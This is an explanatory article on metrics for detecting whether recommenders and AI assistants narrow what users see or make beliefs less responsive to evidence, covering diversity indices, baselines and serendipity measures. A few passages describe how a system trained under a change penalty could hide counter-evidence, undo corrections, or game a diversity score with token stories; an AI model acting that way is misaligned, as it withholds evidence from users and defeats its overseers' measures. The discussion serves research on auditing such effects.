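# How to measure whether an AI system narrows what people see and makes their beliefs less responsive to evidence

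## What narrowing and unresponsive beliefs are, and why measuring change alone misses them

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a particular person will see from far more than anyone could look through. It might choose the next video, the order of posts in a feed, or the stories at the top of a news app. An AI assistant makes a similar selection when it answers a question, because many answers would be accurate, and the one it gives includes some facts and arguments and leaves out others. A system's policy is the rule it uses to choose what to show or say, given what it knows about the user.

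An AI system can narrow what a person sees or make their beliefs less responsive to evidence without changing their opinions, so measuring opinion change alone can miss both effects. Narrowing is a fall in the variety of what the system shows the person. A loss of responsiveness means that a belief moves less than it should when evidence arrives. Entrenchment occurs when beliefs or preferences persist or harden because of either change.

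### How the system and the user shape each other

Suppose a news app shows a reader ten stories a day, spread over four topics. On Monday the reader opens two, both about immigration. The developer retrains the ranking model on those clicks overnight, and on Tuesday five of the ten stories are about immigration. The reader now has fewer chances to open anything else, so Tuesday's clicks look even more like those of someone who cares only about immigration. In this closed loop, users react to the system's output and the developer retrains the system on their reactions, which can narrow what users see even if nobody intends it.

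Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, ran a small loop of this kind with real people. In late 2021, they gave 102 American voters a political news recommender that updated its model of each person after every up-vote or down-vote and used the new model to pick more articles.

With an assistant, the loop can run at two speeds. Within a conversation, what the user types becomes part of the input for later replies, so an opinion stated early can influence all of them. More slowly, a developer may train later models on users' ratings and conversations, which makes the kinds of answers people liked more common.

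Four things in the loop are easy to confuse. Exposure is what the system puts before a person. Consumption is what the person actually opens, watches, reads or buys. Preferences are what the person likes or wants. Researchers can't observe preferences directly, so they have to infer them from choices, using some assumption about how liking something leads to clicking on it. Beliefs are what the person thinks is true and how confident they are in it. Preferences can change without beliefs changing, as when someone gets bored of climate stories but keeps the same views about the climate.

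Confusing exposure with consumption can lead an analyst to blame a system for choices its users made. *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022) compared the news sources that Google Search displayed to participants with the results they followed and with their overall engagement with news. Participants' partisan identity had only a small and inconsistent relationship with what the search engine displayed, a more consistent one with the links they followed, and the most consistent one with their overall engagement. An analyst with only the click records could easily have blamed the search engine. Research on YouTube has often had this limitation. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* that panel studies record what people clicked on but not what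 YouTube recommended to them.

Exposure and responsiveness to evidence also need separate tests, because someone with a varied feed may still not respond to evidence. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes an epistemic bubble, a network that leaves out relevant voices, from an echo chamber, whose members have learned to distrust outside voices in advance. Hearing the missing argument may be enough to get someone out of an epistemic bubble, since they have no particular reason to dismiss an outsider, but someone in an echo chamber can hear the same argument and become more convinced of what they already believed. Nguyen's argument is mostly conceptual and is about communities rather than software.

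### What a penalty on change misses

AI safety researchers have a general tool for unwanted effects that nobody thought to list in advance. The side-effect penalty charges a system for changing something, relative to a baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total reward at each step as

reward = r − β · d(s; s′)

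where r is the reward for the task, s is the state the world is now in, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far apart the two are, and β sets how much the difference costs. With a sensible β, a robot will walk around a vase instead of through it, because the few seconds saved are worth less than the penalty. It will still break eggs when someone has asked for an omelette.

Applied to opinions, this method would subtract d, the distance a user's opinion has moved, but that can miss both narrowing and a loss of responsiveness to evidence. Suppose a user believes that a planned rail line will lose money, with a confidence of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. In January the user's feed covers four topics in equal shares, and a solid piece of counter-evidence would lower the confidence to 0.6, which is the correct level. (Confidence of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1. Evidence that is 8/3 times as likely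 if the claim is false multiplies those odds by 3/8, which leaves 1.5 to 1, or 0.6.) Over the year no such evidence appears, the feed shrinks to one topic, and the user comes to distrust anyone who would report evidence against the claim. When the counter-evidence arrives in December, the confidence stays at 0.8, so d is 0.

| | January | December |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the claim | 0.8 | 0.8 |
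| Topics in the feed | 4 | 1 |
| Drop in confidence that the counter-evidence produces | 0.2 | 0 |
| Drop that it ought to produce | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The penalty on opinion change since January is β × |0.8 − 0.8|, which is zero however large β is. The penalty also creates an incentive for a system trained under it to hide counter-evidence. Showing the user the counter-evidence in January would have moved them to 0.6 and incurred a penalty of β × 0.2, while hiding it incurs none.

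Krakovna and colleagues found the same bad incentive in a simple simulated sushi restaurant. The agent can reach its goal square just as quickly with or without touching a dish that a conveyor belt is carrying toward a hungry diner. When the researchers penalized irreversible changes from the starting state, the agent took the dish off the belt to prevent the diner from eating it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) similarly warn that a recommender that blindly optimizes for closeness to users' initial preferences would act to keep those preferences static.

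The inaction baseline, which Krakovna and colleagues also consider, helps only partly. It is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. For the rail sceptic, this is what the user would believe with another feed, or none. If the other feed would have delivered the counter-evidence in spring, while the user was still listening, the comparison value is 0.6 and the penalty rises to β × 0.2. If the other feed wouldn't have delivered it either, the user's belief is 0.8 in both cases and the penalty is zero again, even though the user can still learn in only one of them.

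The inaction baseline also gives an agent a reason to undo what it was rewarded for, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. For example, an agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts it back to be smashed because the vase would have broken had the agent done nothing. An assistant would have the same reason to let a misconception return if it were rewarded for correcting it and penalized for as long as the user's belief differed from what it would otherwise have been. Krakovna and colleagues propose comparing each step with what would have happened had the agent skipped only its latest action. That comparison misses delayed effects unless the designer also projects both branches forward. This matters because narrowing is mostly a delayed effect of many recommendations, each of which does little.

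Their other proposal, about what d should measure, is more useful here. Relative reachability compares how easily the agent can reach each possible state with how easily it could from the baseline, and averages the losses. It therefore measures lost options rather than movement. By analogy, one could ask which opinions the evidence could still lead a person to hold. Evidence could have brought the rail sceptic to 0.6 in January but not in December, so a measure of this kind would be above zero for a user whose opinion never moved. The analogy is loose because Krakovna and colleagues worked with small grids whose states a computer can list, and nobody can list the states of a person. A more modest way to estimate the same loss is to measure what the feed offers and how the person responds to a given piece of evidence.

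### Three things called a filter bubble

The best-known name for these worries is the filter bubble, a term Eli Pariser popularized in a 2011 book. The book opens with two friends who searched for "BP" during the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. One got investment information and the other got news. Bruns (2019), in *Filter bubble*, complains that Pariser never properly defined the term, so research teams have had to define it themselves, and one team's evidence for filter bubbles may not contradict another's evidence against them. Bruns saw little evidence that filter bubbles exist, especially in search, but the studies he relied on are now at least seven years old.

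In *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?*, Albert, Leysen and colleagues (2026) reviewed what empirical studies had measured. They identified 116 relevant papers published between 2011 and 2024 and coded 40 of them, stopping when further papers added nothing new. They found three recurring meanings of "filter bubble".

- In an *algorithmic exposure bubble*, researchers look at the system's output. A 2023 study by Michiels and colleagues, for instance, measured the variety of topics and political positions in the recommendations of two news websites.
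- In a *user-behavior-narrowing bubble*, they look at what people click, watch or keep coming back to.
- In a *preference-reinforcement bubble*, they look at whether users' tastes and opinions harden or drift over repeated rounds of the loop.

The three meanings give different results for the rail sceptic. A study of exposure finds a bubble, because the feed went from four topics to one. A study of behavior finds one only if the user was opening stories on all four topics in January, since someone who only ever opened the rail stories hasn't narrowed. A study that tracks the position of the user's opinion finds none. Albert and colleagues suggest that this kind of mismatch partly explains why the literature's findings conflict, which seems right. They picked papers for variety rather than as a representative sample, so their review doesn't show how common each meaning is, and they left out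 anything that wasn't about recommenders. None of the three meanings tests whether beliefs respond to evidence. Preference reinforcement comes closest, but a stable taste is different from a belief that no longer responds to evidence.

Narrowing, which happens within one person's feed, can also be confused with homogenization, which is growing similarity between different people's exposure. Homogenization can happen without narrowing, as when everyone sees the same wide range of content. *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon, 2024) separated the two in simulations, though it measured consumption rather than exposure. According to the summary in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026), traditional algorithms made users more alike without much reducing the variety of what each user consumed.

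### Narrower than what?

People also narrow what they read by themselves. Someone who takes up the cello will read more about cellos, and a recommender that then shows them more about cellos is working as intended. *Change Your Perspective, Widen Your Worldview!* (2025) quotes a definition from Michiels and colleagues under which a fall in the diversity of recommendations is a technological filter bubble only if it results from "the choices made by different recommendation stakeholders". A before-and-after count can't establish that cause, because doing so requires a baseline, some alternative to compare the fall against.

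In the news experiment by Liu and colleagues, users contributed to the narrowing. Half the participants could only vote on articles, while the other half could also see what the system had inferred about them and move sliders for topic and political slant. Both groups steered the system toward less politically diverse news. *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found something similar using language models to simulate people choosing films. Prompting the simulated users to explore slowed the fall in diversity more than switching recommendation algorithms did, though prompted language models may not browse as people do. Hosseinmardi and colleagues concluded that consumption on YouTube has mostly reflected individual preferences since the company's 2019 algorithm changes, with recommendations playing "if anything, a moderating role".

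The choice of baseline can determine whether a system appears to influence its users. Carroll and colleagues propose using the path a user's preferences would take under a random recommender, as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. In their simulation, preferences drifted even under random recommendations, in the opposite direction from where engagement-maximizing systems pushed them. Measured against that baseline, a system that kept preferences constant would therefore have influenced them.

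In a 2023 field experiment on the social network X, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active US users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Moving people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one shifted their political opinions in a conservative direction. Moving people the other way had little effect on their views, according to a summary by Nature Asia. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, explains that after the algorithm was switched off, users still followed the accounts they had started following while it was on. A team that had only switched the algorithm off would have concluded that it had little effect on opinions.

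Narrowing isn't always harmful, even when a system is shown to have caused it. Nguyen points out that the world is full of terrible sources and that a good filter excludes them. Bruns lists cases where like-minded company helps people, such as members of vulnerable minorities supporting one another and hobbyists scattered over long distances. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, many users lost political diversity by moving their feeds away from the partisan extremes and toward the centre. Plenty of people would call that an improvement. Whether narrowing is harmful depends on what people stop seeing. Nguyen imagines a social network made up entirely of intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics. Its user would hear all about new opera but might miss that their country was sliding into fascism.

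So anyone who measures these effects, or judges someone else's measurement, needs to settle what is being counted, what it is compared with, and what the result is for. The last is the easiest to forget. If a developer uses an indicator as a training penalty, subtracting it from the training objective, the system will learn to lower that number by whatever means is simplest, such as placing three token stories at the bottom of the feed where nobody scrolls. An audit measures a deployed system and keeps the result out of its training objective, so it creates no such pressure during training. It can also use slower and more expensive methods, such as giving real people counter-evidence and checking whether their beliefs change.

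## Measuring the diversity of what people are shown

To measure how varied someone's feed is, an analyst needs a list of items, a way of sorting them into kinds, and a time period. These choices can change the result as much as the formula does.

### Which list to count

Suppose a news app has 3,000 articles in its catalog. It serves a reader 20 of them, and the reader scrolls far enough to see eight and opens two. To measure narrowing, the analyst should count the 20 articles the app served or, if the app records scrolling, the eight the reader saw, rather than only the two the reader opened. The analyst should also log the catalog, because if editors publish less sport this month, everyone's feed will contain less sport even if the app's recommendation policy hasn't changed.

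The log should record the final list of items shown to each person. *What is Media Diversity and Do Recommender Systems Have It?* (Bengani, Stray and Thorburn, 2023) reports that most recommenders rank items and then reorder them for variety before showing them. A log taken before the reordering would therefore not match what people saw.

Even studies of exposure often measure something other than what people were shown. In *Uncovering the Deep Filter Bubble*, Sukiennik, Gao and Li (2024) studied exposure to narrow content on a Chinese short-video platform, but their data left out videos that users skipped immediately. If the platform had started showing everyone opera clips and everyone had skipped them immediately, the data would have shown no change. The trend over the year also depended on which of the remaining videos they counted. It differed between videos that users had liked, shared,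 commented on or followed someone from, and videos that users had watched more than half of without doing any of those things.

### Scoring one person's feed

In January, the four-topic news app from earlier serves a reader 20 stories, five on each topic. By June, 14 of the 20 are about immigration and each of the other topics has two. The share of the feed on topic c, written p_c, has gone from 0.25 for every topic to 0.7 for immigration and 0.1 for each of the others.

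One standard measure is category entropy:

H = −Σ p_c ln p_c

It is zero when one topic fills the feed and highest when every topic has the same share. Here it falls from 1.39 to 0.94. Those numbers are hard to interpret on their own, because a feed with eight equal topics has an entropy only 0.69 higher than a feed with four. Converting entropy into an effective number of categories fixes this:

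D₁ = e^H

The effective number falls from 4 to 2.56, so the June feed is about as varied as one with two and a half equally common topics.

The Simpson index is the chance that two stories drawn at random from the feed, with replacement, are on the same topic:

λ = Σ p_c²

The Simpson index, λ, rises from 0.25 to 0.52. Some authors use the name for 1 − λ, so it's worth checking which one a study reports. The index also converts into an effective number of categories, D₂ = 1/λ, which falls from 4 to 1.92. This is lower than 2.56 because squaring the shares gives small topics less weight. An "effective number" reported without its formula is therefore hard to compare with others.

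Three other measures are common:

- *Coverage* is the number of categories that appear in the feed divided by the number available.
- The *Gini coefficient*, which economists use for income inequality, is G = Σ_i Σ_j |x_i − x_j| / (2n²x̄), where x_i is the number of stories in category i, n is the number of categories and x̄ is the average number of stories per category. It is zero when all categories get the same number of stories.
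- *Average distance*, or intra-list distance, is the mean of d(i, j) over all pairs of items in the list, where d measures how different two items are. It can use topic labels, but developers usually compute d from the words of the articles.

The table adds a third feed, in which 17 stories are about immigration and each other topic gets one story. For average distance, d is 0 if two stories share a topic and 1 if they don't.

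| | 5/5/5/5 | 14/2/2/2 | 17/1/1/1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category entropy | 1.39 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Effective number, from entropy | 4 | 2.56 | 1.80 |
| Simpson index | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Effective number, from Simpson | 4 | 1.92 | 1.37 |
| Coverage | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Average distance | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Coverage can't show whether a topic got more than a token story, because one story is enough to count it as covered. The Simpson-based number is the hardest to raise with token stories, but for the same reason it is less sensitive to the loss of a small topic that the reader cared about.

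None of these numbers depends on where in the feed a story appears. Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2022), in *RADio*, a set of measures for news recommenders, deal with this by giving the item in position r a weight of 1/r, since people are less likely to look at items further down. The share of a topic is then

p_c = (sum of 1/r over the items on topic c) / (sum of 1/r over all items)

If the three token stories are in positions 18, 19 and 20, the weighted effective number for the third feed is 1.26 instead of 1.80. The weights are a guess about attention, so real scrolling data is better when available.

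The numbers in the table also don't depend on which topics get many stories and which get few. If the reader's feed switched from 14 stories about immigration to 14 about celebrities, with two on each of the other topics both times, every row would stay the same.

### How fine the categories should be

Topic labels usually come in levels. Sport contains football, for example, and football contains individual clubs. Suppose one person's 14 immigration stories all cover the same court case, while another person's 14 cover visas, housing, wages and border policing. The first person's feed is narrower, but the measures that use the four topic labels give both feeds the same score.

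Sukiennik and colleagues looked for this kind of hidden narrowing, which they call a deep filter bubble. They had a year of data on 400 million interactions by 400,000 users who had all registered on the same day. The platform sorted its videos into 58 broad categories, 326 narrower ones and just over 500 at the finest level, and the researchers calculated each user's coverage at every level each week.

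In their example, a deep filter bubble would narrow someone's sports videos over time to football and then to a single team. They found nearly the opposite. Over the year, coverage fell for broad categories, rose at the middle level, and stayed roughly flat at the finest level. They interpret this to mean that the recommender learned each user's broad interests and then showed more variety within them.

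Coverage was lower at the two finer levels, but this is weak evidence that finer categories reveal more narrowing. For most users it was below 10%, compared with around 20% for the broad categories. Someone who watches 100 videos in a week can see at most 100 of the 500 or so finest categories, or about 20%, even if the app picks videos at random. Sukiennik and colleagues also note that a user who sees only a few broad categories can't see the finer categories inside the others. And a lower percentage can still be a larger number of categories. For example, 20% of 58 categories is about 12, while 8% of 326 is about 26.

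They also counted a user as in a filter bubble at a given level if that user had seen fewer categories that week than the median user, and found that the overall proportion of users in a bubble stayed largely constant. This rule only compares users with each other, so it can't show whether feeds in general are getting narrower. No more than half of users can ever be below the median, and if everyone lost a third of their categories, the proportion would hardly change. At least two later works, *A Large-scale Dataset with Behavior, Attributes, and Content of Mobile Short-video Platform* (2025) and *Simulating Filter Bubble on Short-video Recommender System with Large Language Model Agents* (2025), use the same rule.

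Newer work confirms that the level matters but doesn't settle which level narrows most. In the simulation in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, one recommender's lists of toys became less varied across 41 categories but more varied across 191. *PersonaAct* (2026) ran automated test users with fresh accounts on the Chinese video platform Bilibili and found that the variety of recommended categories fell as the test users interacted with it. It also estimated how easily an account could get out of an established bubble, which it calls Bubble Escape Potential. Some fall in variety is likely for any fresh account, since a platform that has no data on a user has little basis for favoring one category over another.

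Items can also be sorted by source, which can show concentration that sorting only by topic can miss. Bengani and colleagues cite an audit of Apple News in which three outlets supplied over 45% of the stories in the algorithmic "trending stories" section. In the "top stories" section, which human editors chose, the top three supplied 24%.

An analyst should choose the categories before looking at the results, report diversity for at least two levels of category detail, and keep the labels fixed. If a platform splits "sport" into six new categories halfway through a study, feeds will appear more varied from that day even if their content hasn't changed.

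### How long a period to cover

A reader who gets only politics on Monday and only sport on Tuesday has an effective number of topics of 1 on each day and 2 over both days. Both figures are correct because they cover different periods. Bengani and colleagues distinguish between variety within a session, which keeps people from getting bored, and variety across sessions, which matters more for whether the range of what someone sees narrows over months. To detect narrowing, the analyst needs to compare several periods of the same kind.

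Topic counts are hard to compare between periods with different numbers of items. Suppose a policy picks each story at random from four topics. A reader who gets five stories will see about three topics on average, since 4 × (1 − 0.75⁵) is 3.05, while a reader who gets 20 will almost always see all four. The lighter user's feed seems narrower even though the policy is the same. In *A Large-scale Dataset*, the proportion of users in a filter bubble stayed stable over seven days among people who watched at least three videos a day and rose steadily among people who watched fewer. The number of videos watched may explain part of this result, because someone who watches two a day is likely to see fewer categories than the median user.

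*Exploring the filter bubble* (2014), an early study of films, avoided the problem by dividing people's histories into blocks of equal size. Tien Nguyen (not the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen) and colleagues studied users of MovieLens, a site that recommends films based on users' ratings. They believed theirs was the first paper to measure the filter bubble as a change in the diversity of content for individual users.

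GroupLens (2014), the research lab behind the study, describes the method. The researchers dropped each user's first 15 ratings, because MovieLens had suggested those films itself to learn the user's tastes. They also dropped the next three months, partly because new users tend to rate films they saw before joining. They then divided the remaining ratings into blocks of ten. To judge how similar the films were, they used the "tag genome", a dataset that describes the content of each film through tags. Finally, they compared two groups:

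- The *following group* took recommendations in at least 50% of their blocks.
- The *ignoring group* never took any.

The films that MovieLens recommended, which Communications of the ACM says appeared in the site's "Top Picks for You" section, became slightly less varied over time. The films people rated also became less varied, but less so for people who followed the recommendations than for people who ignored them. The people who followed recommendations also gave their films higher ratings.

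GroupLens took this to mean that narrowing is "just the natural state of developing preferences" and that recommenders can help against it. The study supports the idea that people narrow even without taking recommendations. The evidence that recommendations help is weaker, because users chose whether to follow them. People who like trying unfamiliar films may be more willing to take suggestions, and they might have narrowed less on any site. The study is also more than a decade old, and MovieLens users had to find a recommended film somewhere else, whereas a short-video app starts the next clip automatically.

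Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar offer an explanation for the result in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*. In their simulation, each user consumed increasingly similar items even without recommendations. Recommendations reduced this narrowing but made different users' consumption more alike.

### One user or many

Pooling data across a whole platform can hide what happens to each person on it. Suppose two readers both start with five stories on each of four topics. One reader's feed moves to 9/9/1/1 and the other's moves to 1/1/9/9. Each reader's entropy-based effective number falls from 4 to 2.77. The two feeds combined still have ten stories on each topic, so the pooled effective number is still 4. If both readers had moved to 9/9/1/1, the pooled number would also have fallen to 2.77.

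Something like this happened at Spotify. Bengani and colleagues report that when the company personalized its podcast recommendations, the diversity of podcasts that individual users streamed fell by 11.5%, while the diversity of podcasts streamed across all users rose by almost 6%. Spotify also used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequal the podcasts' audiences were, and found that personalization spread listening more widely across less popular shows. That was good news for podcast makers, but anyone who had looked only at the Gini coefficient would have missed the narrowing. (These figures measure consumption, so they don't show how far exposure narrowed.)

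These platform-wide figures require only small changes to the formulas. Coverage becomes the share of the catalog that the system showed to at least one user. In the Gini coefficient, x_i becomes the number of users to whom the system showed item i. If n leaves out items that the system showed to nobody, exposure looks more equal than it is.

To measure homogenization, analysts often use the Jaccard overlap between two users' feeds, A and B:

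J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap between two users' feeds is the number of items in both feeds divided by the number in either. If two readers each get 20 stories and have five in common, the overlap is 5/35, or 0.14. The analyst averages the overlap across pairs of users and checks whether it rises over time. Overlap doesn't measure how varied either feed is. It can also be zero for two people who read different articles about the same event. Vrijenhoek and colleagues' fragmentation measure accounts for this by grouping articles that cover the same event and comparing how much of each feed goes to each event.

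*Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, the simulation study by Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon, gives the clearest separation of the two effects. Each item has a genre, represented as a point on a line, and each user has a preferred point on the same line. For user j, let μ_j be the average genre of what they consumed and σ_j² the variance around that average. Then

inter-user diversity = Var(μ_j)

intra-user diversity = the average of σ_j² over users

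Inter-user diversity is low when people's average tastes are similar, and intra-user diversity is low when each person sticks to a small range. If everyone consumes the same number of items, the two add up to the variance of everything consumed, so the total can stay fixed while the parts move in opposite directions, as they did for the two readers. The researchers define the filter bubble effect as inter-user diversity divided by intra-user diversity, and homogeneity as 1/√(inter² + intra²), which is high only when both kinds of diversity are low.

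In the simulation, 1,000 users each chose one item per round for 100 rounds. Users wanted high-quality items close to their preferred genre but could only estimate both quality and genre. When the system showed them how often others had consumed each item, they used the count as a clue about quality. Items near the middle of the genre range had the most potential fans, so they got the highest counts and then attracted still more users. The recommendations therefore made users more alike but changed average intra-user diversity little, which lowered the filter bubble effect.

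That average combines opposite changes in two groups. Users with mainstream tastes consumed a smaller range of genres than they would have without recommendations, while users with niche tastes consumed a larger range because popular items drew them away from their usual choices. A developer who reported only the average would have missed the narrowing among mainstream users, so it's better to report how many users' range narrowed, and by how much.

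The ratio is also ambiguous. If inter-user diversity is 20 and intra-user diversity is 40, the filter bubble effect is 0.5. It falls to 0.25 if inter-user diversity halves, meaning people have become more alike, or if intra-user diversity doubles, meaning each person's range has widened. Studies should therefore report both diversities alongside the ratio. The simulation has only one dimension of taste, so the study is more useful for its definitions than as evidence about any real platform.

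### Comparing a feed with a target

Entropy is highest for an even split, but few people would want a feed with as much chess as news. Researchers can instead choose a target mix and measure how far the feed is from it. They call this calibration when the target is the user's history.

The usual starting point is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where P is the target and Q is the feed:

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x) / Q(x))

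It is zero when the two match. It becomes infinite if the feed leaves out a topic that the target includes, and it changes if P and Q swap places. Vrijenhoek and colleagues prefer the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both with their midpoint M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

They take the square root, which gives a true distance between 0 and 1. Without rank weights, the distance from an even target is 0.39 for the 14/2/2/2 feed and 0.53 for the 17/1/1/1 feed.

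Calibration has a serious weakness as a measure of narrowing, because the feed can change the reading history it is compared with. Suppose a reader's history is evenly split and the app starts serving a 14/2/2/2 feed. The distance between the feed and the history is 0.39. After a few months of clicking on what the app offers, the reader's recent history is also 14/2/2/2. The distance is now zero, and the feed counts as perfectly calibrated to habits it helped create. To detect the narrowing, the analyst has to compare the feed with a fixed target, such as the reader's history from before the study or the mix of articles in the catalog.

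The RADio measures compare a feed with different targets. Calibration uses the user's history, and fragmentation uses other users' feeds. Three more use all the articles available: *activation* measures how emotional the articles are, *representation* covers political viewpoints, and *alternative voices* covers the share of people from minority groups. Vrijenhoek and colleagues tested the measures on six weeks of MSN News data from late 2019. Four neural-network recommenders had topic calibration distances of 0.57 to 0.58, compared with 0.66 for random selection, so they followed people's reading histories somewhat more closely. On representation, the four scored between 0.12 and 0.14, and random selection scored 0.26. *RADio-* (2025) provides simpler code for calculating these measures.

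A higher score isn't automatically better or worse, as *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) also points out. A publisher should aim for a low representation score if it wants its feeds to reflect the political balance of its coverage, and a high one if it wants to challenge the status quo. *D-RDW* (2025) applies the same logic to older measures, scoring recommenders against the best Gini coefficient and average distance that the chosen target mix allows instead of against 0 and 1. People can argue openly about a target chosen this way, whereas using plain entropy makes an even split the target without anyone having to choose it.

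### Variety of topic and variety of viewpoint

Critics of these measures object that a feed can cover many topics and still present only one side of each. The rail sceptic could get five stories each on transport, health, crime and schools, all from writers who think the government wastes money, and the effective number of topics would be 4. If another reader got 20 stories about the rail line, with strong arguments for and against it, the effective number would be 1.

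The objection is right, and researchers who study news have made it for years. *Recommenders with a mission* (2020) describes a gap between computer scientists, who often define diversity through technical metrics such as average distance, and scholars of media and democracy, who use the word for much larger ideas. Diversity can also be defined at a level in between, as the range of aspects of an issue that get covered. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks*, use "tunnel vision" for discussion that concentrates on a few aspects, which can happen even when people haven't split into like-minded groups. For instance, coverage of the rail line might be all about cost and leave out travel times and pollution. Some researchers have therefore tried sorting articles by how they frame an issue, as in *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity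 in News Recommendations* (2025).

The same formulas work with viewpoint labels in place of topic labels, but good viewpoint labels are much harder to get. To measure representation, Vrijenhoek and colleagues used software to find the politicians and parties that each article mentioned, so an article attacking a party and one praising it would get the same label. To measure alternative voices, they counted a person as a minority voice if the software found the person's name in an article but couldn't link it to a Wikipedia page. They acknowledge that they had no correct labels to check the software against, and that the measures that relied on simpler data showed clearer differences between recommenders.

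The formulas can also favor the wrong kind of political variety. Entropy and the RADio measures treat every pair of categories as equally different, so replacing a moderate left-wing party with a far-left one counts the same as replacing it with a far-right one. Average distance accounts for similarity, but a recommender that maximized it would drop moderate articles in favor of extreme ones. On a scale from 0 (far left) to 1 (far right), 20 articles split equally between the two ends have an average distance of 0.53, while 20 articles spaced evenly along the scale have an average distance of only 0.37.

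So topic measures can only support claims about topics. To support a claim about viewpoints, it's probably best to start with a few disputed questions, sample what the system served, and have people label which side each article supports and what evidence it gives. For the rail sceptic, the most useful number might be how many of the year's stories contained any evidence that the line would make money.

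## Measuring novelty and serendipity

A varied feed can still contain nothing new to the reader. Suppose the news app shows someone five stories on each of four topics, and they saw all 20 on another site yesterday. The effective number of topics is still 4, the highest possible, because entropy and coverage depend only on what is in the feed. Measuring novelty also requires data on the reader.

An item is novel if the user hasn't seen it before. It is unexpected if it is hard to predict from the user's history, and serendipitous if it is unexpected and the user values it. A new album by someone's favorite band is novel but not unexpected. A song can also be unexpected without being novel, as Binst and Smets (2026) point out in *The Serendiptionnaire*, if the listener already knows it but usually plays very different music.

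Researchers don't use terms such as "novelty" and "serendipity" consistently. *Topic-Level Bayesian Surprise and Serendipity for Recommender Systems* (2023) notes that the published definitions often overlap and are sometimes identical. For example, one of the models in *LLMs for User Interest Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2024) treats an item as novel if its topic cluster has never appeared in the user's history, a definition closer to unexpectedness.

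### The standard calculation

To decide what counts as unexpected, the analyst needs a stand-in for what the user would have expected. The usual stand-in is a simple recommender, an approach that Chen, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *How Serendipity Improves User Satisfaction with Recommendations?*, credit to a 2010 paper by Ge, Delgado-Battenfeld and Jannach, among others. The analyst removes every item that the simple recommender would also have suggested, then counts how many of the remaining items the user finds useful:

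serendipity = |(R \ P) ∩ U| / |R|

Here R is the list the real system recommended, P is the simple recommender's list, R \ P is everything in R that isn't in P, and U is the set of items the user finds useful.

Suppose the app recommends these ten stories to someone who mostly reads about immigration:

| Story | On the most-read list | About immigration | Useful to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Asylum ruling | Yes | Yes | Yes |
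| 2. New visa rules | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Housing for refugees | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Border police budget | No | Yes | No |
| 5. Election poll | Yes | No | No |
| 6. Cup final | Yes | No | Yes |
| 7. Celebrity wedding | Yes | No | No |
| 8. Restored tide mill | No | No | Yes |
| 9. Chess tournament | No | No | No |
| 10. Bond yields | No | No | No |

If the simple recommender suggests the most-read stories, then stories 1, 5, 6 and 7 are expected. Six stories are left, the reader finds three of them useful, and the score is 3/10. Other simple recommenders give other scores:

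| Simple recommender | Unexpected stories | Unexpected and useful | Serendipity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most-read stories | 6 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Immigration stories | 6 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Both of these lists together | 3 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Ten random stories from a catalog of 3,000 | About 10 | About 5 | About 0.5 |

Every row has the same recommendations and reader, but the highest score is five times the lowest. In the last row, the simple recommender almost never suggests the same story as the app, so the score is just the share of stories the reader found useful. A team could therefore make its system look more serendipitous by comparing it with a worse simple recommender. Some researchers divide by the number of unexpected items instead of the length of the list, which would turn the 0.3 in the first row into 0.5.

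Fixed cutoffs have a similar problem. *A Universal Framework for Offline Serendipity Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Tokutake, Okamoto and colleagues, 2025) criticizes a method that counts an item as unexpected if it is not among the 50 highest-rated or the 50 most popular items. The cutoff is the same for every user, including those who never look at popular items.

Narrowing can raise the serendipity score when the simple recommender uses the reader's recent history. Suppose a reader follows football in January, so a story about the cup final counts as expected. If the app then stops showing sport, the same story counts as unexpected by June. The reader still likes football, so the story adds to the score, even though the app is only bringing back something it took away. As with calibration, using the reader's history from before the study prevents this.

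### Asking users directly

Chen and colleagues surveyed 3,039 users of Mobile Taobao, a Chinese shopping app, in December 2017 and January 2018, and analyzed responses from 2,348 of them. Each person saw one product from one of four recommenders, chosen at random, and rated it on five-point scales for qualities such as relevance, novelty and unexpectedness. The researchers could ask about serendipity directly because Chinese has a common word for a pleasant surprise.

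Four of the ratings predicted serendipity, together accounting for 62% of its variation. Timeliness was the strongest predictor, with a standardized coefficient of 0.37, followed by relevance (0.26), unexpectedness (0.23) and novelty (0.18). The standard calculation leaves out timeliness. How much a product differed from those someone usually bought had no direct link to serendipity and only a weak link to unexpectedness. The researchers describe these links as causal, but each person gave all the ratings in one sitting, so someone who liked the product may have rated it highly on everything.

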